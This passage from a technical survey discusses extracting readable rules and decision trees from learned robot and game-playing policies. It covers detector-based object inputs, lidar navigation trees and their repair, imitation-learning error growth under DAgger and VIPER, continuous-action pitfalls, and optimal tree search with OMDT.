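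Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, replaced the true objects with the output of a learned detector. The detector learned to find moving objects from 2,048 short, unlabelled sequences of play by a random agent. A rule-extraction program called ECLAIRE then turned the trained action selector into if-then rules. The table shows average scores over five games for the version of the agent whose rules did best with detected objects. The highest possible score is 21 in Pong and 100 in Boxing.

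| Input | Controller | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| True objects | Network | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| True objects | Rules | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Detected objects | Network | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Detected objects | Rules | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| Pixels | Network | 16.4 | 90.3 |
| Screen | Human player | 9.3 | 4.3 |

In Boxing, switching from true to detected objects lowered the network's score by 28 points. Converting the network to rules lowered the score by only about two points with true objects but by 13 with detected ones, though five games are too few to measure this precisely. Imperfect detection may therefore both mislead the controller and make it harder to copy.

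In Pong, the rules did almost as well with detected objects as with true ones in the best of four versions, which differed in the number of features and the size of the network. The other three versions usually lost when given detected objects, with average scores of −7.6, −3.2 and −3.8.

The detector's accuracy didn't predict these losses. It was most accurate on Boxing, where the losses were largest, and slightly less accurate on Pong, where it often missed the ball. The losses on Boxing may have been large because an accuracy score counts an object as found even if its position is slightly off, and a boxer has to judge the distance to the opponent precisely. In Skiing, the detector correctly identified about four in five objects, but it labelled many trees as the player. The experimenters expected this to confuse any controller and didn't train one for the game.

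The program also sets the features of an undetected object to zero, so the object is indistinguishable in a rule from one whose features really are zero.

A readable policy needs named features, but even with true objects, the rules weren't easy to read. Grandien and colleagues concede that ECLAIRE produced many rules with long conditions, and that several rules with different actions could apply at once. Because a majority vote then decides the action, a reader who finds one rule that applies still doesn't know what the agent will do.

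Grandien and colleagues describe three related agents that express their policies in logic. NUDGE uses a trained network to guide the search for logical rules. EXPIL invents some of the predicates (the named conditions in the rules) so that experts don't have to supply them all. BlendRL combines logical rules with a neural policy, which lets it cope when the available concepts are not enough, but the neural part remains unreadable.

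Atari games are visually much simpler than the scenes a robot's camera records. Pong has three moving objects, each of which always looks the same, in front of a plain background. There are no shadows or changes in lighting, and the camera doesn't move. Grandien and colleagues could even restrict the detector to the parts of the screen where moving objects can appear. Their method also relies on motion between frames to find objects, and they doubt that this will work as well in more complex scenes. When a robot moves, stationary objects such as walls also move in its camera image.

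### Lidar grids and trees for navigation

With lidar, designers can avoid an unreadable detector. Lidar measures distances, and a fixed calculation can convert them into features with a plain meaning. Roth, Liang and Manocha (2021), in *XAI-N*, used this approach to extract trees for a small wheeled robot that must reach a goal among obstacles and pedestrians.

The robot's lidar measures 512 distances across 240 degrees, leaving a blind area behind the robot. The program divides the scanned area into 10 columns, each 24 degrees wide, and 7 rows, which end 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres from the robot's centre. This gives 70 cells, and the program records which of them contain an obstacle. It also keeps the grids from the two previous steps, so that the policy can detect movement. With two numbers for the goal's position and one for the previous action, there are 213 features:

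3 × 70 + 2 + 1 = 213.

A person can describe each of these features in words, for example "there is an obstacle 0.7 to 1 metre away, just left of straight ahead". The features don't specify what the obstacle is. The robot also doesn't use the lidar data to recognise its goal, because a radio positioning system supplies the goal's location.

The policy chooses from six actions: drive forward, forward-left or forward-right; rotate left or right on the spot; or stop. This avoids the problem of continuous outputs but makes the robot's movements coarser.

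Roth, Liang and Manocha trained a neural teacher in increasingly difficult simulated scenes, then extracted a tree from it with a version of VIPER. They tested both on an arrangement of obstacles that neither had encountered in training. The tree crashed in 67% of runs, while the teacher never crashed but oscillated in every run, turning back and forth as it passed obstacles.

To collect training data, *MSVIPER* (Roth, Liang and colleagues, 2022) records the teacher in several simulated environments, such as one with fixed obstacles and one with moving obstacles, whereas plain VIPER, as the paper used it, records the teacher in only one. MSVIPER combines the recordings into one dataset, repeatedly fits trees to random samples of it, and keeps the tree with the highest reward in test runs. Using several environments helps because a collision ends the run, and a single environment may contain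 few of the near-collisions where the right action matters most.

They compared the two methods on obstacle avoidance and on a harder task, in which the robot has to leave a room, find a person in a warehouse and follow them.

| Task | Policy | Reward per step | Nodes | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | Neural teacher | 0.29 | – | – |
| Obstacle avoidance | VIPER tree | 0.23 | 2,651 | 25 |
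| Obstacle avoidance | MSVIPER tree | 0.30 | 411 | 16 |
| Find and follow | Neural teacher | 0.464 | – | – |
| Find and follow | VIPER tree | 0.097 | 2,073 | 22 |
| Find and follow | MSVIPER tree | 0.19 | 1,681 | 20 |

In obstacle avoidance, MSVIPER's tree matched the teacher with less than a sixth as many nodes as VIPER's tree. The MSVIPER tree's 411 nodes consist of 205 tests and 206 leaves, and a single decision can take up to 16 tests. A person can trace one decision but would struggle to keep the whole tree in mind.

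In the find-and-follow task, MSVIPER's tree earned only about 41% of the teacher's reward, though that was twice what VIPER's tree earned. The teacher and the tree use the same features, so the gap must come from the copying rather than from missing information. Either the tree is too coarse or its training data didn't cover the states it reached. Extraction really succeeded only in the other task, obstacle avoidance.

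### Editing the tree

A tree has an advantage over a network even when it performs worse, because a person or a program can find the leaf that causes a problem and change it. Roth and colleagues wrote programs to repair several faults this way, without retraining.

A robot freezes when it stops in front of a stationary obstacle, because its input then stays the same and the tree keeps choosing "stop". To find the leaves that cause this, the program checks every leaf whose action is "stop". The tests on the path to a leaf limit which grid cells can be occupied at each of the three time steps. If the limits are the same at all three steps, the leaf covers situations in which nothing moves, and the program marks it. It then replaces "stop" with a rotation, to the left if most of the obstacles are on the right and otherwise to the right. The robot turns until it reaches a state with a different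 action. The search needs no test runs, because the program can read the conditions directly from the tree.

Oscillation occurs over several steps, so it can't be found by inspecting a single leaf. To find it, the program runs the tree in simulation and records which leaves produce alternating left and right turns. It can then give such a leaf a slower action. If the leaf also handles other states well, the program can instead split it so that only the states that led to oscillation get the slower action.

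The table shows the results of both studies. The vibration and outdoor oscillation values are scores rather than percentages, and lower is better.

| Study and fault | Nodes in the tree | Nodes edited | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAI-N, freezing | 621 | 30 | 28% | 0% |
| XAI-N, oscillation | not given | 11 | 95% | 6% |
| XAI-N, blocking a person's way | 1,559 | 381 | 0.7% | 0% |
| MSVIPER, freezing | 319 | 12 | 100% | 5% |
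| MSVIPER, oscillation | 1,429 | 11 | 96% | 6% |
| MSVIPER, outdoor vibration | 17 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| MSVIPER, outdoor oscillation | 17 | 2 | 0.092 | 0.076 |

The indoor repairs for freezing and oscillation are impressive because each changed at most 5% of the nodes. The two indoor oscillation results may come from the same tree, since they are very similar and both involved editing 11 nodes, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The text of the later study by Roth and colleagues suggests that the tree with 100% freezing came from plain VIPER. An MSVIPER tree fitted to fewer samples didn't freeze at all.

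The oscillation repair in XAI-N also reduced crashes from 67% of runs to 4%. Roth and colleagues don't explain why, but the new actions are slower, which probably gives the robot more time to react near obstacles. The edited tree earned more reward per step than the teacher (0.241 compared with 0.226), at least partly because the reward function penalises oscillation. Most people would still prefer the teacher, which oscillated but never crashed.

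Features that can't identify objects can make a policy harder to repair precisely. In the warehouse task, the robot sometimes blocked the person it was following. The grid has no feature for "person", so the repair program had to treat any nearby obstacle as one. It changed 381 of the tree's 780 leaves to make the robot drive forward or turn away, which stopped the blocking but lengthened the average path from 9.45 to 17.3 metres. With nearly half of its leaves changed, the tree no longer closely copied the teacher. A feature that distinguished people from boxes would have allowed a much narrower edit, but it would have required a detector.

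Outdoors, on uneven ground, the edits reduced vibration by about 9% and oscillation by 17%. These edits were also much simpler. To reduce vibration, for example, the program can shift the threshold of a test on how fast the robot is rolling or pitching. Roth and colleagues also ran trees on real robots indoors and outdoors.

### What pooling hides

Most lidar policies reduce the number of inputs by pooling, or combining many rays into one value. In *Immersive Explainability*, de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025) pool 360 rays into 15 sectors of 24 degrees and keep only the shortest distance in each. This is cautious because the robot never overlooks the nearest obstacle. Pooling also leaves a tree with 15 distances to test instead of 360.

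But pooling can hide an opening. Suppose the robot is three metres from a doorway 0.8 metres wide. The doorway takes up about 15 degrees of its view, which is less than one sector, so every sector that includes part of the doorway also includes part of the wall. Each sector keeps only the shortest distance, so the readings resemble those from an unbroken wall. The doorway can't fill a whole sector until the robot is about 1.9 metres away, or 0.9 metres if the sector edges are badly placed.

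A sector also has the same value for a thin post as for a wall at the same distance. The grid in XAI-N loses similar details. Its outermost cells are one metre deep and up to 1.7 metres wide, so a person can walk half a metre inside one cell without changing any feature. The policy then can't distinguish the person from a piece of furniture.

If the teacher receives the pooled values, as in both of these systems, pooling limits what the teacher can learn but doesn't lower the fidelity of the rules, so measuring fidelity won't reveal this limit. If the teacher uses the full scan and only the rules use pooled values, the earlier limit on fidelity applies.

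De Heuvel and colleagues tried to make a pooled policy understandable without extracting rules. They calculated how strongly each sector's distance affects the robot's forward speed, then highlighted the corresponding objects in virtual reality. Twenty-four people ranked five objects by their importance to the robot. Agreement with the correct order, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one), rose from 0.42 without the highlights to 0.52 with them. Ignoring ties, this means people ordered about 7.1 of the ten possible pairs correctly without the highlights and 7.6 with them.

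This is a small gain, because the correct order came from the same scores that the highlights displayed. De Heuvel and colleagues' highlights can point to important objects, but they don't provide rules about them, such as whether a closer object makes the robot slow down or speed up. The simulator also supplied the identity of the object each ray hit, which a real robot would need a detector to determine.

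### Naming features automatically

Defining features by hand takes time, and the designer may forget something important. A network can produce compact features on its own, but they come without names. Qian, Zhao and colleagues used an image network to compress the 28,224 numbers of an Atari input into 16 features and fitted trees to them. In a tree for MsPacman, the path to one action begins like this:

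- Feature 12 is at most 14,173.283.
- Feature 4 is at most 2,304.729.
- Feature 2 is at most 6,694.608.

This is only slightly better than a rule about pixel 4,017. Each feature now summarises the whole picture, but Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features have no clear meaning. They asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to work out the tree's action in given states. This can test whether people can follow the tree, but they can check that one number is smaller than another without learning whether either number has anything to do with ghosts.

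The method builds its trees from very little data. It looks for states on the boundary between two actions and queries the teacher for its action there. For the nine actions in MsPacman, this gave 36 states, one for each pair of actions. A tree for one of the teachers still scored slightly higher than that teacher. In RoadRunner, another Atari game, a tree outscored its teacher but agreed with it in only 54.7% of states, so it is a poor explanation of the teacher even though it may be a usable policy.

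Qian and colleagues plan to obtain meaningful features from vision-language models, networks that process both pictures and text. The model could answer questions about each frame, such as "is a ghost close to the player?", and a tree could use the answers as features. This would produce real rules, but it is only a proposal so far. The vision-language model would replace the object detector, so it would bring the same risks of missed objects and misleading labels, with a much larger unexplained network. It might also be too slow for a robot that must act many times per second.

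A simpler use of the model would be to name an existing feature. An experimenter could show it pictures in which Feature 12 is high and pictures in which it is low, and ask it to suggest a name. This would yield only a label, which could be wrong. If the label were "ghost nearby", the experimenter could test it by editing ghosts into and out of the pictures and checking whether Feature 12 changes.

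### Concepts inside vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the soup in the basket", and produce commands for a robot arm. They connect words with actions, so researchers have looked for named concepts in their activations, the numbers that the network computes between input and output.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) matches parts of the network with words by comparing the vectors that the network's units contribute with the vectors that represent words. It then groups units that match related words, such as words for speed or direction. Increasing the activity of such a group while the robot is running changes the robot's behaviour without retraining. This is good evidence that the group affects, for example, the robot's speed. A rule would also need to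 state the conditions under which the model activates the group by itself, which this intervention doesn't show.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, carried out a much larger study of five VLAs. They trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild activations from a small number of active features, here 64 at a time. The hope is that each feature will stand for one thing. To name the features, they compared tasks that involve a concept with tasks that don't. A feature scored highly for a concept if it was much more active in the tasks with the concept and was often among the 64 active features. They found 79 concepts related to motion, objects and space.

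These labels are less certain than they look. If a bowl always stood in the same place during training, a feature that is active in bowl tasks could represent either the bowl or the place. To distinguish the two, Grant and colleagues recorded a model's activations during one task and inserted them while the model was performing another task in a different scene. One model, π0.5, then followed the recorded path in 99.6% of 1,968 runs, regardless of where the objects now were. On a real robot arm, the experimenters moved the target object by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the old position and grasped either nothing or the wrong block.

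Grant and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a movement tied to fixed coordinates rather than a general idea of the task. The insertion experiment alone is weaker evidence for this than the 99.6% suggests. In the tests across scenes, they replaced activations in layers 16 and 17 of the part that generates actions. If these layers are close to the output, replacing their activations largely determines the commands, regardless of what the rest of the model represents. Other models followed the recorded path much less often, 52.1% of the time for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. However, tests that did not involve insertion also support this conclusion. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which small changes in object positions reduced the success rate of two VLAs to zero and that of π0.5 to at most 38%.

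A model can also represent a concept without using it. All five VLAs encode the instruction in their activations, yet on one group of tasks, one of them, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 99.2% of runs with the instruction and 96.0% without it, apparently because the scene alone was enough to determine the task. On another group, where the scene did not determine the goal, removing the instruction cut success from 98.8% to 12.0%. A rule such as "if the instruction mentions soup, reach for the soup" could therefore match every recorded action in the first group and still be wrong about what caused those actions.

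The 2026 paper *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* examines this question more directly by changing the instructions given to π0.5 and a newer version of GR00T, and copying activations between runs to find where the models process the changes. It aims to locate a computation inside the network rather than write out a policy.

All of this work provides labels and ways to intervene, but no rules. To get rules, someone would have to fit a tree that predicts the robot's commands from the named concepts, then let the tree control the robot. A result from Grant and colleagues suggests this will be difficult. π0.5 plans 50 steps at a time and has a separate set of activations for each step. When the researchers averaged the activations over these steps before rebuilding them, the rebuilt activations still captured more than 95% of the variation, but the robot's success rate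 fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The average no longer distinguished between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task, and a list of 79 concepts would discard far more information.

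## How small copying errors grow over a run

A surrogate can copy its teacher almost perfectly on recorded data and still fail when it controls the robot. For example, if a rule steers a car slightly too far to the right, the car drifts toward the edge of the lane. The teacher never drove there, so the recordings contain no examples of how to steer back. The surrogate's next action is then little better than a guess and may carry the car even further out. This difference between the states used to fit the surrogate and the states it reaches when in control is called distribution shift.

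### Why the loss can grow with the square of the run's length

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Suppose that a run has T steps, that each step can cost at most one point, and that the surrogate disagrees with the teacher in a share ε of the states the teacher visits. Then

lost return ≤ T²ε.

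The surrogate does exactly what the teacher would have done until their first disagreement. The chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is at most Tε, and a disagreement can ruin at most T steps, so the bound is T × Tε, or T²ε. Ross and colleagues point out that losses on some tasks do grow with T², so no better general limit exists for plain imitation.

Suppose a car has a 1% chance of leaving a track at every step and can't get back on. The chance that it is still on the track after 100 steps is 0.99^100, or 37%, and it spends about 37 of the 100 steps off the track on average. If the car recovers immediately, each mistake puts it off the track for only one step, so the average is 100 × 0.01 = 1 step.

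| Chance of a mistake per step | Steps | Still on the track, no recovery | Average steps lost, no recovery | Average steps lost, immediate recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37% | 37 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90% | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 82% | 19 | 0.2 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 37% | 368 | 1 |

As long as mistakes are rare, doubling the length of the run almost quadruples the loss, as the second and third rows show. A robot that receives 50 commands per second takes 1,000 steps in 20 seconds. If its mistakes are unrecoverable, a surrogate with 99.9% fidelity has only a 37% chance of getting through those 20 seconds.

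### Letting the surrogate drive

DAgger (dataset aggregation), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues introduced, collects the missing examples by putting the surrogate in control:

1. The teacher controls some runs, and the experimenter fits a first surrogate to the recorded states and actions.
2. The surrogate controls the next runs. The teacher may take over at randomly chosen steps, less often in each round.
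3. The teacher labels every state reached in these runs with the action it would have taken there.
4. The experimenter adds these examples to all the earlier ones, fits a new surrogate to the whole collection, and returns to step 2. At the end, the experimenter keeps the surrogate that did best in validation.

Acero and Li's alternation of teacher and surrogate on a four-legged robot is a variant of step 2 with a fixed schedule.

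Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A human driver was the teacher, and the surrogate steered by a weighted sum of the colours in a small version of the game image. With plain imitation, extra human laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained almost no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. The surrogate had the same form in both cases, so plain imitation must have failed because of its data.

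A similar problem arose in a Mario game, where the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The imitator sometimes got stuck against an obstacle because no recording contained this situation. DAgger put Mario in these states during training, and the imitator learned to get out of them.

The guarantee for DAgger is that, after enough rounds, one of the surrogates satisfies

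lost return ≤ uTε + a constant.

Here ε is the error on the states that the surrogates themselves reach. The factor u is the most loss that a single wrong action can add if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can always recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the loss grows only in proportion to T. But if the wrong action sends the car off a cliff, even a perfect teacher can't recover, so u can be as large as T and the limit is T²ε again. DAgger can still make such falls rarer, but it can't reduce the loss from each one.

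DAgger's guarantee is weaker for readable rules than for networks or weighted sums. A small tree may not be able to fit both normal driving and all the recoveries, so ε stays large however many rounds the experimenter runs. The proof also requires mathematical properties that tree-fitting methods lack, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, so DAgger is a sensible procedure for trees but has no proof for them.

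A neural teacher may also provide bad actions to copy. DAgger queries the teacher in states that it may never have visited during its own training, and its actions there are not guaranteed to be good recoveries.

### VIPER: weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger treats all disagreements as equally bad, so a tree may spend many of its leaves on states where the choice of action hardly matters. VIPER uses the teacher's value estimates to avoid this. Q(s, a) is the return that the teacher expects if it takes action a in state s and then continues as usual, and V(s) is the same quantity for the teacher's own choice of action. The weight of a state is

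weight(s) = V(s) − (the lowest Q(s, a) of any action a).

Suppose that on a straight road the expected returns are 50 for steering straight, 49 for left and 48 for right. The weight is the highest return minus the lowest, which is 2. At the edge of a sharp left bend, the returns are 50 for left, 10 for straight and 0 for right, so the weight is 50, which is 25 times as large.

The algorithm has the following steps:

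1. Run the current policy several times. In the first round this is the teacher, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Label each visited state with the teacher's action and add it to the dataset.
3. Draw a new training set from the whole dataset, choosing each example with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a tree to this training set with the standard CART algorithm.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4, then test all the trees and keep the best one.

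For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of 10 runs each. They compared VIPER with ordinary DAgger by the size of the smallest tree each needed to reach a given return, where 21 is a perfect score.

| Return in Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Both methods let the tree play during training, so the difference probably comes from the weights. Bastani and colleagues prove a guarantee only for a version of the algorithm whose fitting method has mathematical properties that tree-fitting lacks, so it doesn't cover VIPER itself. The guarantee limits the loss to Tε plus a nearly constant term. It doesn't need the factor u from DAgger's limit because ε already counts each error by its weight. The limit is therefore low only if the surrogate is accurate in the critical states.

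Weighting doesn't help in every task. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, applied VIPER separately to each agent in a game where two defenders try to hide which of two targets an adversary should reach. Against a range of opponents, the defenders succeeded in 33% of games with VIPER's trees and 24% with trees fitted only to the teachers' recordings. For the adversary, the figures were 41% and 42%. Milani and colleagues suggest that the adversary's strategy is simple enough to learn by plain imitation. The games also lasted only 25 steps, which left little time for errors to build up. The plain trees lacked both the weights and the corrective data, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

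### Why the weight is awkward for continuous actions

With three possible actions, finding the lowest Q takes three evaluations of the teacher's value network. When the action is a set of torques, the experimenter has to search a continuous space at every recorded state. For half-cheetah, that could mean checking all 86 million joint actions of the earlier grid each time. Numerical optimisation needs less computation but can stop at an action that is only the worst among nearby actions. The result is also unreliable, because the worst possible action is unlikely to be well represented among the actions used to train the value network.

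Even a correct answer would be of limited use, because a surrogate for a running robot usually gets a torque slightly wrong and hardly ever chooses the worst possible combination. The harm from such a small error depends on how quickly the return falls as the torque moves away from the teacher's choice.

An experimenter could measure this directly by changing each motor's torque slightly in both directions, which takes 12 extra evaluations per state for half-cheetah. Another option is to weight each state by

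Q(s, teacher's action) − Q(s, surrogate's action),

using the surrogate from the previous round. This needs no search, and it is the quantity that VIPER's weight was designed to limit. However, it changes with every new surrogate, so a state could lose its weight as soon as the tree got it right and then be forgotten in the next round.

*ORCAID* doesn't use value estimates. In its version of DAgger, it keeps the states where the surrogate's action differs significantly from the teacher's, then clusters and resamples them as it did the teacher's own states. This selects for large errors, which aren't necessarily the ones that hurt performance.

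### Distilling with the advantage function

Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, propose a method called EXPLAIN that uses the value of every action instead of only the worst. It relies on the advantage function,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

which is zero for an action as good as the teacher's usual behaviour and negative for a worse one. The experimenter records some runs by the teacher, including the Q-values of all actions, and then needs no further access to the teacher or the task. Training adjusts the surrogate to raise its average advantage on the recorded states, with a penalty for differences between its action probabilities and the teacher's. If the surrogate is too simple to copy everything, the advantage term makes it give up the cheap details first.

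The method comes with a guarantee. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

surrogate's return − teacher's return ≥ (average advantage) − γ/(2(1 − γ)³) × D².

The average is over the states that the teacher visits, and D is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. The second term accounts for distribution shift, because policies that act differently reach different states. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the factor in front of D² is 495,000, while the highest possible return is 100, so the guarantee is useless unless D is below about 0.014. If two deterministic policies disagree in even one state, D is at least 1. The formula is a reasonable guide for training, but it can't guarantee how well a realistic surrogate will perform.

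Dispoto and colleagues tested the method with surrogates that score each action by a weighted sum of the features. On an inverted pendulum with 100 possible actions, they used 3, 5 or 10 recorded runs and repeated each test six times. Imitation alone performed almost as well as the teacher, and adding the advantage term gave a higher average return with less variation. But they had designed the task so that many of the 100 actions apply the same force. This favours the new method, because imitation alone penalises a surrogate for choosing an action equivalent to the teacher's, while the advantage term doesn't. On Mountain Car with 50 levels of force, imitation alone was sufficient.

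The surrogate was easiest to read in a financial trading task, where it reduced to a simple rule of buying if bid volume exceeds offer volume and selling otherwise.

EXPLAIN doesn't yet handle truly continuous actions, which Dispoto and colleagues leave to future work. Its experiments divide the force into levels instead. The fixed dataset is another limitation, because it contains no examples of what the surrogate should do in states that only its own mistakes lead to. The advantage function doesn't fill this gap, since it measures how harmful a mistake would be if the teacher took over afterwards.

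### A closer copy can control worse

With continuous actions, the limits T²ε and uTε are not useful if ε is the share of states where the learner's action differs from the teacher's. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a learner can have an average error close to zero and still, in the worst case, almost never match the teacher's action exactly. Then ε is 1 and the limit T²ε is T², which is more than the largest possible loss in a run. The measure therefore has to be the size of errors instead of their frequency, but a small error can still have large consequences.

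A simple system shows how. Let x be a robot's deviation from balance and u its correction, and suppose that

next x = 1.2x + u.

Without correction, the deviation grows by 20% per step. The teacher uses u = −x, which shrinks it to a fifth each time. Now compare two surrogates:

- Surrogate A always outputs zero near balance, as a leaf with a fixed output might. Its error is the size of x. A deviation of 0.01 grows to about 0.95 in 25 steps.
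- Surrogate B overcorrects with u = −2.1x. Its error is 1.1 times the size of x, so it is the worse copy in every state. But the next deviation is −0.9x, and the robot swings back and forth with shrinking deviations until it is balanced.

A also appears very accurate on the teacher's recordings, because the teacher keeps x so close to zero that an output of zero is almost right. Cubist's results on the inverted double pendulum fit this pattern, with the same average error as *ORCAID* but a much lower return.

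Simchowitz and colleagues prove that such growth can be unavoidable. If the system is unstable, as a balancing pole is, there are tasks in which the error grows exponentially with the length of the run for every method that learns only from recordings, including any method of fitting trees. They also prove exponential growth for smooth, deterministic surrogates in some tasks where disturbances die out by themselves. In these tasks, the error grows at least like 1.05^T up to a ceiling, where T is the length of the run, and 1.05^100 is about 131. This second result applies to a single smooth formula but not to a tree, because a tree's output jumps at its thresholds. In a simulation of one such task, doing nothing eventually worked better than any of the learned policies.

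These are worst cases. The same paper proves that plain imitation works with little growth in error if the teacher keeps the system stable and its recordings are spread widely enough around its usual path. This supports the common practice of adding noise during data collection, as Al-Tamari and Kadour did with their pendulum. *ORCAID* adds noise to the states instead, with a standard deviation of 0.15 on features that run from 0 to 1.

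Changing what the surrogate predicts can also slow the growth of errors. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) combines more varied data with action chunking, in which a policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out before checking the state again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that errors can grow like 2^T over T steps for a policy that sees only the current state. With chunks of k actions, the limit is of the order of (k + 1)^(T/k) if the policy can predict whole chunks well. For 40 steps and chunks of eight, this reduces the factor from about 10^12 to 59,049. A policy that chooses a new action at every step, but bases it on an older state, has the same limit. Rules could use either method, but the robot would then react later to a push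 or an obstacle.

### When the teacher is available only in simulation

DAgger and VIPER need many runs with an unfinished surrogate in control, and some of these runs end in crashes. Experimenters therefore usually do the runs in simulation, but the finished rules have to work on a real robot. The examples of recovery come from states that the surrogate reaches in the simulator. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, or the real motors respond later, the robot will reach other states, and distribution shift returns.

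Surrogate B shows how serious this can be. Suppose that deviations on the real robot grow by only 5% per step instead of 20%, so that

next x = 1.05x + u.

The real robot is easier to balance than the simulated one, and the teacher's rule u = −x still works. But surrogate B now turns a deviation of x into −1.05x, so its swings grow by 5% per step until the robot falls. Simulated runs with the original value of 1.2 would not have revealed this, however many were done. The proof by Simchowitz and colleagues also relies on the fact that a policy can stabilise one system and destabilise another that looks equally harmless. If the designer knew exactly how the real robot behaves, they could consider only surrogates that keep it stable.

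VIPER's weights have the same weakness because the teacher learned its values in simulation. If a simulated robot never slips on a turn, the states before a turn get low weights, and the tree may copy the teacher's actions less accurately in those states.

One remedy is to vary friction, mass and delays between simulated runs, much as MSVIPER samples from several scenarios, so that the surrogate must work for a range of possible robots. A few runs at 1.05 would have exposed the problem with surrogate B.

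Experimenters can also use the neural teacher after a real run to label the states in the robot's log, as long as the log contains all of the teacher's inputs. This can fail if the teacher relies on information that only a simulator provides, such as the exact height of each foot or the identity of every object. The first real runs would still use rules that nobody has corrected for the real world, so someone has to supervise those runs or have a safe controller ready to take over.

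## Random dynamics, random policies and hidden state

Different sources of randomness cause different problems for rules. With random dynamics, the same action in the same state can have different results because a wheel slips, the wind gusts or a pedestrian turns, which mostly makes rules harder to understand. With a random policy, the controller may choose different actions in the same state, which makes rules harder to fit. With hidden state, the sensors give the same readings in situations that require different actions, so sometimes no fixed rule that uses only the current readings can work.

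### Random dynamics

In the grid task Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. In the version that Vos and Verwer (2023) used in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, the agent moves in the chosen direction only a third of the time. Otherwise it slips to one side or the other with equal probability.

Suppose that the agent has a wall on its left, a hole on its right and the goal somewhere below. The obvious choice is to go down, but going left is safer:

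| Choice | Possible results, each with a probability of 1/3 |
|---|---|
| Down | move down; slip left, hit the wall and stay; slip right into the hole |
| Left | hit the wall and stay; slip up; slip down |

A good policy may therefore contain the rule "if there is a hole on the right and a wall on the left, push against the wall". The agent then leaves the cell after 1.5 steps on average and never falls into this hole. Someone who read only the rule would probably take it for a mistake, because the reason for it lies in the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which the rule doesn't contain. The rule also leaves out the condition that the floor is slippery. On a floor that isn't, the agent would push against the wall forever. A designer could make such a rule easier to understand by adding the risk of falling for each action, such as 33% for "down" and 0% for "left".

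Deterministic rules can be optimal even when the dynamics are random. If the controller can observe the full state, some optimal policy needs no memory and always picks the same action in a given state, a standard result that *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) cites.

Random dynamics make rules harder to compare. If a tree succeeds in 70% of runs, an estimate of that rate from 100 test runs has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. VIPER and DAgger keep the surrogate that did best in testing, so with too few test runs they may keep one that scored well by chance over a better one.

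No study seems to vary the amount of randomness in a task and measure how the size, fidelity and return of the extracted rules change. Frozen Lake would suit this experiment because the researcher could gradually raise the chance of slipping and calculate the best policy exactly each time. More slipping would carry the agent into more states, so the rules would probably have to cover more of the grid.

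### Computing the best tree from known probabilities

If the designer knows all the transition probabilities, a program can search for the best small tree without a teacher. Vos and Verwer's method, OMDT (Optimal MDP Decision Trees), does this with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers. Its central variable, x(s, a), is the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted by γ. The program maximises the return,

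Σ x(s, a) · R(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. For every state s, the visits must balance:

Σ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a) · x(s′, a).

The left side adds up the agent's departures from s over all actions. On the right, p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the sum counts arrivals from all other states and actions. Further constraints force the policy to be a tree in which every node tests one feature against one threshold and every leaf has one action. They also require x(s, a) to be zero unless the leaf that contains s prescribes a.

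The solver tracks the best tree found so far and an upper bound on the performance of any tree of the same size. When the best tree's performance reaches that bound, this proves that no better tree of that size exists. Extraction methods such as VIPER can't prove this, even when they find the best tree.

Vos and Verwer compared OMDT with VIPER on 13 tasks, using trees with three levels and at most eight leaves. VIPER's teacher was the exact optimal policy, so a poor teacher can't explain VIPER's results. The table shows five of the tasks, with returns scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 1.

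| Task | States | VIPER | OMDT after 2 hours | Proved optimal for its size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | yes |
| Frozen Lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | no |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 | no |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | no |

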